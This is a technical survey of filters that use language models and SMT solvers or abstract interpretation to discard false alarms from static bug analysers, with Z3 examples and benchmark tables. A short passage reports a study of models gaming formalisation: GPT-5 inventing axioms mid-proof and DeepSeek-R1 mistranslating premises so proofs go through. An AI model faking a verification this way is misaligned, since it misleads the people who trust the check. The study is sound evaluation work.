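The division is safe because `i` is always even. A tool that writes out the first ten iterations can prove only that no crash happens within ten iterations. To cover every iteration, it needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. Here i = 2k, for some integer k, is enough, because 2k = 7 has no integer solution. Finding a useful invariant is easy in this fragment but can be very hard in real code. Without one, the tool can treat `i` as an arbitrary number after the loop. It won't miss a crash that way, but the solver will return i = 7 and the false alarm will remain.

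Aliasing means that two names refer to the same memory. Suppose a program sets `p.value` to 0, sets `q.value` to 5 and then divides by `p.value`. The division fails if `p` and `q` are different objects and succeeds if they are the same one. A tool can represent memory as an array indexed by addresses and let the solver check both cases. Ten pointers form 45 pairs that might be aliases.

Strings have no fixed length. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *VULSOLVER*, give the example of a web program that reads a file whose name the user supplies. An attacker could use ".." in the name to climb out of the intended folder, so the program rejects names that contain it and puts "/tmp/files/" in front of the rest. For a file name f, the condition for an attack is:

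¬contains(f, "..") ∧ contains("/tmp/files/" + f, "..")

This has no solution because the prefix contains no dots and so cannot supply either of the two. Solvers with a theory of strings can handle short formulas of this kind. They have much more trouble when a program decodes the name, replaces parts of it in a loop or matches it against a complicated pattern.

Multiplying unknowns can also make a formula hard to solve. The formula for x² + 1 is easy, but if a branch tests whether p × q equals some large fixed number, with p and q both above 1, the solver has to factorise that number. Machine integers have only finitely many values, so the solver can in principle always find an answer, but it may run out of time first.

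### LLM4PFA: adding one condition at a time

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, a filter for static analysers that reduces this strain by encoding as little as possible. One of the paper's examples is a false alarm that the analyser CodeQL raised in the Linux kernel. A pointer, `tun_info`, starts as NULL, and the code dereferences it about a hundred lines later. In between, the code sets two variables, `connected` and `md`, so that both are true only if `tun_info` is not NULL. The dereference runs only if both are true, so it cannot crash on a NULL pointer, but many unrelated conditions surround the ones that show this.

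LLM4PFA receives the pointer, its source and sink, and the chain of function calls between them. It then works through the chain one function at a time:

1. It uses the control-flow graph to select the branches that decide whether execution reaches the next call or the sink. The conditions around that point must be true. The conditions that would trigger an earlier `return`, `goto`, `break` or `continue` must not be fully met. LLM4PFA ignores all other branches.
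2. A language model translates the selected conditions into Z3 constraints and merges them into a script. Z3 checks whether they already contradict one another.
3. If they don't, an agent infers which values the variables and function calls in the conditions can take, given the starting state "`tun_info` is NULL". For a function call, the agent fetches the function's code and can go on to fetch the functions called inside it, for up to five rounds.
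4. LLM4PFA adds each inferred range to the script as soon as it is ready and runs Z3 again. In the example, the range "`connected` and `md` are not both true" contradicts the condition for reaching the sink.
5. At the first "unsatisfiable", LLM4PFA stops and dismisses the warning. Otherwise it moves on to the next function and carries over what it has learned about the arguments. A warning that survives every function stays on the list.

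If a script fails, the model gets the error message and up to three attempts at repair.

The selection in step 1 avoids listing paths. If every route to the sink must satisfy the selected conditions, one contradiction among them rules out all the routes. Stopping at the first contradiction is also logically safe, because no further condition can make a contradictory formula satisfiable. For the same reason, a wrong range can contradict a correct branch condition, and no condition that LLM4PFA adds later will correct the result.

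Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA with GPT-4o-mini on 364 warnings that the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck had raised in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Libav. Labelling the warnings by hand took about 100 person-hours, and 45 were real bugs. LLM4PFA removed 72 per cent of the false alarms about null pointers, 86 per cent of those about buffer overflows and 96 per cent of those about the use of freed memory. It wrongly dismissed 3 of the 45 real bugs.

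All 45 were null-pointer bugs. The 67 warnings of the other two types were all false, so they cannot be used to test whether LLM4PFA loses real bugs of those types. For null pointers, the share of warnings that were real rose from 15 per cent before filtering to 36 per cent after. Three other language models removed somewhat fewer of the false alarms, 62 to 69 per cent, and lost more of the real bugs.

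Du and colleagues then tested LLM4PFA on CodeQL's null-pointer warnings with parts of the system switched off. The full version removed 71 per cent of the false alarms and kept 91 per cent of the real bugs. A version that put all the constraints into one script removed only 30 per cent of the false alarms, mainly because so many scripts failed, and kept 94 per cent of the real bugs. In the kernel, the difference was a single bug, which the full version lost because it had selected the wrong branch conditions. The single-script version kept that bug only because its script failed. Without the agent that fetches the code of called functions, LLM4PFA removed 26 per cent of the false alarms and kept 85 per cent of the real bugs. So most of the filtering depends on the ranges that the agent infers, which Z3 accepts without checking them against the code.

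Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on commercial code in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They collected 433 alarms about null pointers, array bounds and divisions by zero in the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent. Developers had confirmed 105 of them as real bugs. They compared LLM4PFA with a plain prompt and with LLM4SA, which gives the model the warning and hundreds of lines of surrounding code and asks for a judgement. Each cell shows the percentage of false alarms removed, then the percentage of real bugs kept.

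| Model | Plain prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 / 66 | 84 / 84 | 98 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 / 83 | 89 / 72 | 94 / 88 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52 / 62 | 96 / 65 | 98 / 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 / 84 | 92 / 86 | 95 / 86 |

LLM4PFA dismissed between about 13 and 26 of the 105 real bugs, depending on the model. That is a larger share than in the earlier test and far too many for a filter that discards findings without human review, although the study's abstract describes LLM4PFA's recall as high. However, LLM4PFA took less than a minute per alarm on average and cost at most 12 cents, whereas Tencent's reviewers needed 10 to 20 minutes.

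The table also gives some support for leaving out the solver. With DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, LLM4SA kept as many real bugs as LLM4PFA and removed nearly as many false alarms. With GPT-4o, LLM4SA kept more real bugs but also left more false alarms.

### When the language model does the solving

VulSolver also describes its work as constraint solving, but it contains no SMT solver. A static analyser finds chains of function calls that lead to a dangerous operation, and a language model examines each pair of caller and callee. In the file-reading example, the model has to judge whether the call can happen and whether the argument can still contain "..". VulSolver passes a short conclusion from each pair to the next, so the model does not have to reread earlier code. It summarises side functions separately, such as the one that rejects names with "..".

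Li and colleagues tested VulSolver on 1,023 cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a public test set for security scanners. With the model Kimi-K2, it flagged all 531 vulnerable cases and 22 of the 492 harmless ones. When they removed the summaries of side functions, it still flagged every vulnerable case, but precision fell from 96 to 59 per cent because it also flagged roughly 360 of the harmless ones. They conclude that language models readily notice possible vulnerabilities but struggle to recognise what makes them impossible to exploit.

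A filter must recognise exactly that. Perfect recall is also less reassuring from a model that tends to call code vulnerable, since a tool that flags everything has perfect recall too.

The Python study tested how well models follow long paths, using 509 recorded runs of programs that solve programming puzzles. The runs averaged 103 branch statements each, and the models had to find an input that would reproduce each run exactly. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 66 per cent of them. Beyond 50 branch conditions, even the strongest models were mostly below 40 per cent accuracy. The score of o4-mini fell to 50 per cent when the prompt left out the loop iterations, and to 20 per cent when it left out which branches the run had taken. A prompt about a path should therefore include both. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may handle longer paths.

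In this task, running the proposed input exposes any wrong answer, but there is no input to run when a model dismisses a path as infeasible. The same researchers built a collection of 2,010 paths, 258 of them infeasible and 1,445 ending in a division by zero. They found that models could only partly tell the kinds of path apart, and that long reasoning sometimes led models to the wrong answer.

A filter can also add the solver's result to the prompt and let the language model decide. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of such designs measure only the end result, not how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence. Other recent systems restrict the model's role. *RECON* (2026) works backwards from a target call and has a model interpret the branch conditions along the way, but accepts an interpretation only if it agrees with evidence from static analysis. Li and colleagues'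 kernel-driver filter has the model reconstruct the missing context and leaves the verdict to program analysis. In their test, which included GPT-5.5, this filter lost none of the 40 confirmed bugs, while the filters that let the model decide lost some with every model tried.

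## When the formula does not say what the program does

An "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the formula the solver received, and in LLMDFA a language model writes that formula separately for each path.

Wang and colleagues audited the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote for LLMDFA. About 79 per cent of the scripts for divisions by zero encoded the path condition correctly, compared with 89 per cent for cross-site scripting and 76 per cent for command injection. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates should not be taken as estimates for current models.

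More than a fifth of the division scripts were wrong, yet LLMDFA's path check, using the same model, accepted 99 per cent of the feasible paths. This is possible because a wrong formula often gives the same answer as the right one. A test that compares only the verdicts will therefore miss many encoding errors, and these errors can make the check miss real bugs in other programs.

### "And" in place of "or"

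In the Java program from the previous section, execution reaches the division on line 4 only if `Math.abs(b) > 1`, that is, if b > 1 or b < −1. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote `And(b > 1, b < -1)`. It tended to produce this condition while repairing its script. The first version passed `Math.abs` directly to Z3 and crashed, LLMDFA sent back the error message, and after some rounds the script ran.

No number is both above 1 and below −1, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable" whatever the rest of the path contains. For line 4 this happens to be the correct verdict, since `b` is 0 there. But suppose that line 3 tested `n` instead of `b`, and that some caller passed 5 and 0. The division would then crash, and the same mistake would hide it:

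```
n, b = Ints('n b')
s = Solver()
s.add(b == 0)                  # error condition
s.add(And(n > 1, n < -1))      # should be Or
print(s.check())               # unsat, but n = 5, b = 0 crashes
```

Even the version with `Or` is not exact. Java's `Math.abs` returns −2³¹ for the input −2³¹, because 2³¹ does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. This input therefore passes the guard in the formula but not in Java. The mismatch can make the filter keep a false alarm, but it cannot make the filter discard a real bug.

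### Functions and variables outside the prompt

Another of Wang and colleagues' cases comes down to two lines, in which `coin` returns true or false at random:

```
if (coin()) data = 0; else data = 2;
if (coin()) result = 100 / data;
```

The program crashes if both calls return true. LLMDFA does not fetch the code of such functions, so the language model has to guess what the condition means. If it treats the second call as false, LLMDFA does not report the bug.

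The cautious encoding again uses a separate unknown truth value for each call. One shared unknown would be enough here, but not if the second line were `if (!coin())`. The crash would then require the first call to return true and the second to return false. A script with a single unknown r would encode this as r ∧ ¬r, which is unsatisfiable, so the solver would miss the crash.

Global variables cause similar trouble. In a third test program, a global flag starts as false. One function sets it to true and then calls a second function, which divides by zero only if the flag is true. LLMDFA reads only the flag's initial value and may conclude that the division never runs.

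### A number that changes when the program stores it

The bug in the Android audio driver that Li and colleagues describe depends on the width of a number. In simplified form, with an array `items` of 16 elements, the code is:

```
long v = value_from_user();     // 64 bits
if (v > 16) return ERROR;
int n = v;                      // 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = next_value();
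```

The last valid index is 15. A model that thinks of `v` and `n` as ordinary integers would write:

```
v, n, i = Ints('v n i')
s = Solver()
s.add(Not(v > 16))              # the guard lets v through
s.add(n == v)
s.add(i >= 1, i < n)            # some iteration of the loop
s.add(i >= 16)                  # past the end of the array
print(s.check())                # unsat
```

The arithmetic is correct, since i stays below 16 if v is at most 16 and n equals v. A filter would therefore discard the finding and miss a real bug.

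The mistake is `n == v`. When the program stores a 64-bit number in 32 bits, it keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to adding or subtracting a multiple of 2³². Adding 2³² turns the input −(2³² − 17), which passes the guard, into 17, and the loop then writes to `items[16]`. Bit-vectors can express this:

```
v = BitVec('v', 64)
n = Extract(31, 0, v)           # the lowest 32 bits
i = BitVec('i', 32)
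s = Solver()
s.add(Not(v > 16))              # Z3 compares these as signed numbers
s.add(i >= 1, i < n)
s.add(i >= 16)
print(s.check())                # sat
```

The solver may return a different value of `v`, since many negative numbers work. Using mathematical integers can also cause harmless errors, because they allow values that do not fit into 32 bits. The code declares the width of each variable and whether it is signed, so a parser or compiler can supply this information instead of the language model.

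Bit-vectors do not protect against a bad assumption. Li and colleagues warn that a model might limit the value to between 0 and 16, which is plausible for normal use of the driver. With that constraint added, the second script also returns "unsatisfiable".

### Catching a wrong formula

A filter can run several checks before it trusts an "unsatisfiable", starting with the cheapest.

It can first solve each branch condition without the rest of the path. The solver should find one input that satisfies the condition and another that violates it, because programmers seldom write a test that always comes out the same way. `And(n > 1, n < -1)` fails this check, and so does a script that has replaced an unknown function with `False`. Some real conditions are constant, such as a switch for debugging code, so a failure does not prove that the encoding is wrong, but it is a good reason to keep the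 finding until somebody has looked at it. The integer version of the kernel example passes, because both v ≤ 16 and its negation have solutions.

The second defence is to leave a value unconstrained unless the code determines it. Wang and colleagues propose an over-approximation that does this. It assumes that any condition on a global variable can be satisfied, and encodes only simple conditions such as `p != 0`. The filter will keep more false alarms, but leaving out the other conditions avoids the risk of encoding them wrongly.

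For the conditions that remain, the filter can obtain a second encoding, ideally from a different model or from a compiler, and ask the solver whether the two ever differ:

```
n = Int('n')
first  = And(n > 1, n < -1)
second = Or(n > 1, n < -1)
s = Solver()
s.add(Xor(first, second))       # true when exactly one of them holds
print(s.check())                # sat, for example n = 2
```

Here the solver finds a number on which the two encodings disagree. An answer of "unsatisfiable" would have meant that they were equivalent. Running the Java condition on that number shows which encoding is right. If nobody can run the code, the filter should discard the finding only when both encodings make the path impossible. This is safe as long as at least one of them is an over-approximation.

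Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models may both have left out the width of `n`. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that the errors of different language models are correlated.

The filter can also use a language model to translate the formula back into words, which makes an error such as "n is greater than 1 and less than −1" easy to recognise. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use this method on mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They first remove all comments so that the translator has to work from the formal statement. A second model then compares the translation with the source. They warn that a single model doing both jobs may detect an inconsistency and ignore it.

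Mei and Douglas also evaluate statements at sample points, where the statement's form allows it. On one test set, this check flagged 41 statements that had been labeled "correct", and all 41 were defective, mostly because the source text was wrong. A bug filter could similarly run a branch condition and its encoding on a few thousand inputs and compare the results. Small numbers would expose the And-for-Or mistake, but the kernel mistake only shows when the inputs include numbers too large for 32 bits.

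The last check is for vacuity. A result is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other, because contradictory assumptions imply everything. Mei and Douglas found a case in their Lean translation of a reference work on mathematical functions. The source lists certain zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of increasing absolute value, but the translation required their real parts to increase instead. No complete list of these zeros has that property, so the theorem's assumptions could not all hold, and its proof compiled. Every other method in their comparison accepted the statement. Their vacuity check replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof did not depend on the conclusion.

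A bug filter should check its assumptions by solving them alone, without the path or the error condition. These assumptions are the input ranges, the supposed return values of functions and the starting state. If they have no solution, every finding will look impossible, and the filter should discard none of them. Deleting only the error condition is not enough, because the formula may still have no solution if the path itself is impossible, as in the C fragment with the null pointer. Solving the assumptions alone will not catch those that are consistent but too narrow, such as a `v` between 0 and 16.

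Mei and Douglas tested their checks together on three labelled test sets. Between 2 and 9 per cent of the statements that passed were wrong, compared with 4 to 16 per cent when GPT-5.5 judged the translation directly. But the checks also flagged 15 to 45 per cent of the statements labelled correct, although some of those labels were mistaken. This trade-off is reasonable for a bug filter, because a flag only means that a finding stays on the list.

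### Suggestions that cannot change the verdict

A better arrangement is to use the language model only where its mistakes do no harm. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents LinguaArray, a system that does this for formulas about every element of an array. Such formulas are hard because the solver has to pick the elements that matter from what may be infinitely many candidates.

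Take an array a of numbers, and suppose that the program writes x at position t. One of the paper's examples combines three conditions:

0 ≤ t < n

x < 0

for every i with 0 ≤ i < n, the updated array holds a number ≥ 0 at position i

The condition on every i contradicts the fact that the array holds x at position t, as checking i = t shows. Solvers may not find this position when the formula contains many auxiliary definitions. LinguaArray has a language model propose positions, then replaces "for every i" with the condition at just those positions. The new formula is weaker than the original, so if the solver finds it unsatisfiable, the original is unsatisfiable too. If the model proposes only positions other than t, the weaker formula stays satisfiable, which doesn't show whether the original is satisfiable.

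LinguaArray also works in the opposite direction, with the model proposing extra constraints that might help the solver find a solution, such as requiring two indices to differ. Any solution of the stricter formula also solves the original. If the stricter formula has no solution, the added constraints may have ruled out solutions of the original, so LinguaArray accepts "unsatisfiable" only after the solver confirms that the original formula F implies each added constraint c, by showing that F ∧ ¬c has no solution.

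Lv and colleagues tested the system on 1,015 formulas, allowing 20 minutes for each, including the time the language model took. Z3 solved 141 alone and 701 with the model's suggestions. cvc5's total rose from 321 to 659.

The implication check would have helped LLM4PFA, the filter in which an agent infers value ranges and Z3 treats them as facts. A range is safe to add if the encoded code implies it, but the check cannot confirm a range when the code is too complicated to encode. LinguaArray starts from a finished formula, so its guarantee does not cover the translation that produced the formula.

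### Claims that start as sentences

The programming language defines what a branch condition means, but when the claim is an English sentence, the translator also has to decide what the sentence means. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of such sentences into formulas, and much of the evidence about its errors comes from mathematics.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three ways in which a well-formed translation can be unfaithful. *Error induction* turns a correct statement into a false formal one, *silent correction* turns an incorrect statement into a true formal one, and *semantic drift* changes the meaning but keeps the truth value. Error induction is the dangerous kind for a bug filter, because it turns a correct report into an unsatisfiable formula. Silent correction is worse for a tool that approves a model's answers, because the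 tool will certify a wrong answer that the translation has corrected.

In one of their examples, a solution step contained the condition 3ˣ = 5, and they made the step wrong by changing a 45 to 51. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong result followed vacuously. When the step contained the original 45, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

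The benchmark has 12,784 steps from human-checked solutions, each paired with a version that a language model altered to make it invalid. A translator translates both versions, and an automatic prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves an invalid step, the translator has corrected the step. The method gives only a lower bound on translation errors because the prover sometimes fails and cannot detect drift. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

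Cornish and colleagues tested four models trained specifically for this task and four general ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. All the specialised models often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the specialised model that best preserved correct steps, silently corrected errors more than the others on the three harder collections of problems. The general models did this much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the specialised models' training, which rewards statements that can be proved. A specialised translator may therefore be a poor choice for checking claims that might be false.

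#### Translating there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested back-translation on laws, using 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model judges which of the three steps went wrong, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, up to three times.

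They also used a small separate language model to compare the original rule with its back-translation, and counted "drift" when the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. The table gives percentages, and the two drift columns refer to the rules after repair.

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drift among equivalent rules | Drift among the others |
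|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 85 | 9 | 14 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61 | 83 | 14 | 35 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 86 | 24 | 45 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67 | 79 | 20 | 38 |

Rules that failed the equivalence check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, so the check is somewhat informative. But across all the repair methods tested, about 16 per cent of the rules that passed still drifted. The drift measure is noisy, because the small model it relies on has known biases and may misjudge legal text.

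One of the paper's authors checked translations of 25 rules without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found fewer errors than those verdicts suggest. The author judged 13 of the 14 passing translations faithful, and 8 of the 11 failing ones. The other four had only a minor detail wrong. A failed round trip is therefore weak evidence against the first translation, because the later steps may have caused the difference.

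The more serious weakness is that both formulas can share an error. If the first translation drops a condition, the English made from it lacks the condition too, and so does the second formula. The solver then correctly reports that the two formulas are equivalent. Two encodings made separately from the original text are more likely to expose the omission, because the second translator works from text that still contains the condition.

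Amrollahi and colleagues also looked at the 26 rules that no repair method could fix for at least one model. Some needed a concept that the formal vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that change with the circumstances. Ordinary policies and requirements often contain such wording.

#### Statements that compile and mean something else

Lean accepts any well-formed statement, whether or not it says what its author meant. Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations compile but are unfaithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, built from GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements. Two language-model judges accepted translations as faithful for only 57.7 per cent of the statements, and rejected translations that compiled for another 29.5 per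 cent. Human reviewers checked all the rejected translations. They confirmed errors for 23.8 per cent of all statements and judged the translations of the other 5.7 per cent faithful.

One error resembles the problem with `Math.abs`. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is true if all the matrices are invertible, an assumption the textbook leaves implicit. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity matrix, so the formal statement is false.

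Feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. As with LLMDFA's repairs, the problem is that error messages push a model towards output that runs, and the model may produce it by changing the meaning.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94 and 96 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83 per cent for each model and rejected 54 of their compiling translations. Two newer models reviewed those 54 and found real errors in only 4, attributing most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or in the textbook. However, the review had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human labels, and nobody reviewed the translations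 that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how much a rejection means. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

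With m and f both at 10 per cent, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are real errors if the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent are if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. As translators improve, an unchanged judge's rejections become mostly false alarms. This is tolerable in a bug filter, where rejecting an encoding only means that the filter keeps the finding.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cheat by distorting the translation so that a proof goes through. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in words and had them write both the axioms and the proofs in Lean. Between 87 and 99 per cent of the outputs compiled. When a model wrote everything in one go, they found no systematic cheating, and the models tended to report failure even when prompts encouraged them to force a proof.

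Separating translation from proof revealed two kinds of unfaithfulness. GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms during the proof, and comparing the proof with the earlier translation exposes them. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, so its proofs matched its translations and the comparison did not expose the errors.

#### A commercial system

Amazon sells this kind of translation as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for AI applications. A customer supplies a policy document, such as a company's rules on leave, and a language model turns it into logical rules that people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, the service translates the answer into the same vocabulary and checks it against the rules with automated reasoning. As in the comparison of encodings described above, it makes several translations and can report the answer as ambiguous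 if they disagree.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case. Accuracy also combines two errors with very different consequences, confirming a statement that does not follow from the policy and failing to confirm one that does. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the approach, reports soundness above 99 per cent, meaning that the system very rarely made the first error. Soundness does not count the second, so a system that confirmed nothing would have no errors by this measure. The figure also cannot be assumed to hold for a new policy whose rules nobody has checked, because an error in the rules affects every later verdict.

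Ordinary code should report every solver verdict to the user, because a language model can misstate it.

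## Discarding false alarms without discarding real bugs

After checking a finding's data flow and path condition, a filter can discard the finding if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the formula allows everything the program can do. The choice is harder when the analysis gives no answer, because keeping such findings takes review time and discarding them can mean missing real bugs.

The Clang Static Analyzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, can use Z3 to cross-check its own reports. According to LLVM's documentation, it accepts a report if Z3 finds the path condition satisfiable and rejects it if Z3 finds the condition unsatisfiable or can't decide. Much of this design is meant to save time. *Taming Z3 query times*, a proposal on LLVM's developer forum, describes groups of reports in which Z3 hit its 15-second limit many times in a row. The documentation now lists much tighter, configurable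 limits, such as 300 milliseconds for one query, beyond which Clang drops the whole group of equivalent reports. In January 2025, LLVM also made Clang retry an undecided query up to twice by default. Retries help when a query times out by chance, but Clang still loses any bug whose path condition Z3 fails to decide on every attempt.

EVIDENT, the kernel-driver filter by Li and colleagues, uses the opposite rule. It has three possible outcomes and discards a finding only after the first:

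- *Not a bug:* the analysis harness passed every check, and a program analyser ruled out the reported error.
- *Still a bug:* the analysis finished but could not rule out the error. This does not confirm the bug.
- *Unresolved:* EVIDENT could not obtain an acceptable harness or a usable result.

### Building a small program around a warning

EVIDENT starts from a static analyser's warning, which must name the untrusted source, the sink, the error condition, the places the value passes through and the chain of function calls. A language model then writes a C harness that enters the program somewhere along the reported call chain, because precise analysis of the whole kernel would take too long and analysing the sink's function alone would lose the conditions that earlier code establishes.

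In the audio driver from the previous section, the chain starts where the kernel receives a request from a user's program and runs through the kernel's sound framework to the driver function that writes to the array. The framework calls this function through a pointer, so a harness that starts in the framework has to create a control object and connect it to the right function. A harness that starts in the driver function skips this step but has to build the objects that the framework would have supplied. The model can look up definitions in the kernel source while it writes the harness.

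The harness includes the real driver code, prepared with the kernel's own build settings, and stand-ins for some kernel functions. The model specifies which objects exist and how they connect, but it may not choose numerical inputs. Instead, it must write `x = abstract_value(x)`, which lets `x` take any value its type allows. The audio driver's 64-bit input can therefore still take the negative values that trigger the bug. EVIDENT also rejects harnesses that fill a whole object with zeros, because this would limit fields the model never examined to a single value.

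### Three checks on the harness

A harness can still hide a bug, so EVIDENT runs three checks on each harness before it accepts a verdict. Li and colleagues illustrate the checks with mistakes that models made in their runs.

The *input range* check looks for inputs whose possible values the harness has narrowed. One model correctly gave an index its full range, then added a test that ended the harness if the index was too large, which removed the values that the warning was about. EVIDENT compares an input's possible values just after the harness sets it with those just before the original code runs. If any are missing, the harness fails the check. Limits imposed by the original code don't count, because they apply later.

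The *sink reachability* check ensures that the analyser reaches the reported operation, called the sink. Another model built an object with a single field, although the real structure has other fields before it. The driver code then read past the end of the object, and the analysis stopped there, so it never reached the sink and raised no alarm. An unreached sink is acceptable if the original code never reaches it either, for example because a build setting disables the branch that contains it.

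EVIDENT's *path reachability* check rejects a harness if it cannot reach one of the places in the reported data flow but can reach a later one. In one harness, a function pointer was null, so the driver skipped the reported transfer and used a fallback that led to the same sink.

After a failed check, the model receives the result and may revise the harness. If the model runs out of attempts, the warning stays on the list as unresolved.

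### An analyser that covers all paths at once

The verdict comes from Eva, the abstract interpretation tool in the program-analysis platform Frama-C. Eva tracks a set of possible values for each variable through the program and combines the sets where two branches meet, rather than solving a separate formula for each path. The resulting sets are over-approximations, so they can include values the variable never takes.

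One of the false alarms in Li and colleagues' test involved code like this, simplified here:

```
unsigned count = value_from_user();
if (count > MAX_PARAMS) return;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < count; i++)
    ids[i] = next_value();
```

The kernel defines `MAX_PARAMS` and the length of `ids` under different names, but both are 18. After the guard, `count` is between 0 and 18, so `i` is between 0 and 17 inside the loop and every write is safe. Eva can establish this without treating each number of iterations as a separate path. When GPT-5.4 mini was asked to judge the same warning itself, it identified the need to compare the two constants but never looked them up, so it left the false alarm in place. When the same model only had to build the harness, Eva made the comparison and EVIDENT removed the warning.

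For the audio driver, where the bug is real, Eva cannot rule out the error.

EVIDENT first runs Eva with a quick, imprecise setting, then with a precise one for up to 15 minutes. If the precise run times out, EVIDENT uses the quick result. This is safe because both settings over-approximate the harness, although the quick one is more likely to leave a false alarm.

A filter that uses an SMT solver can also give every input the full range of its type and keep every undecided finding. The same approach works here because Z3 examines only the formula, just as Eva examines only the harness.

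### The test on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two filters that leave the decision to a language model. The first was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the full kernel source. The second was Codex with an extra instruction to avoid dismissing real bugs and to keep a warning when in doubt.

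The other was BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* that models tend to classify code as safe if it contains a check, even one that does not work. In their example, a function limits a number to the size of an array, but only when a certain setting is on. BugLens first has the model ignore all checks and assess what an attacker could do with full control of the value. The model then collects the conditions along the path and assesses whether they prevent the harm. In the original tests, BugLens raised the share of warnings that were real from 10 to 72 per cent. For the comparison with EVIDENT, Li and colleagues switched off the first step because their labels record whether an error can occur, not whether it is a security risk.

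All the filters in this table used GPT-5.5. The last two columns follow from the counts.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Bugs lost (of 40) | Findings left | Share of these that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 38% |
| Codex, told to be cautious | 123 | 11 | 66 | 44% |

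Of the 141 findings BugLens discarded, 14 were real bugs. A reviewer who sees only the remaining findings would miss this and slightly prefer BugLens or the cautious Codex to EVIDENT. Telling Codex to be cautious was worthwhile, since it saved seven real bugs and left only one more false alarm, but Codex still discarded some real bugs.

EVIDENT again lost no bugs with three other models, and it removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. BugLens lost 14, 17 and 4 bugs with the same models, respectively. EVIDENT was less useful with weaker models because they often failed to produce an acceptable harness. It left 47 warnings unresolved with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with one with GPT-5.5.

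These results also support keeping unresolved warnings. Three of GPT-5.4 mini's 47 unresolved warnings were real bugs, and a filter using Clang's rule would have discarded them. Codex and BugLens rarely abstained, but in all seven cases where they did, the warning was a real bug.

Of the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5, 22 involved safety checks that were in the code but that Eva could not use to rule out the error. Another 21 involved simplified stand-ins that left out limits the real functions impose. In nine cases, the harness skipped a check in a calling function. Better stand-ins and a more precise analyser could therefore remove more false alarms without relying more on the model.

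### Which safeguards prevented the losses

Li and colleagues also ran EVIDENT with some of its restrictions removed, again with GPT-5.5.

| Input values | Checks on the harness | Final verdict | False alarms removed | Bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by the model | no | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| full range of the type | no | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| full range of the type | yes | model | 98 | 4 |
| full range of the type | yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

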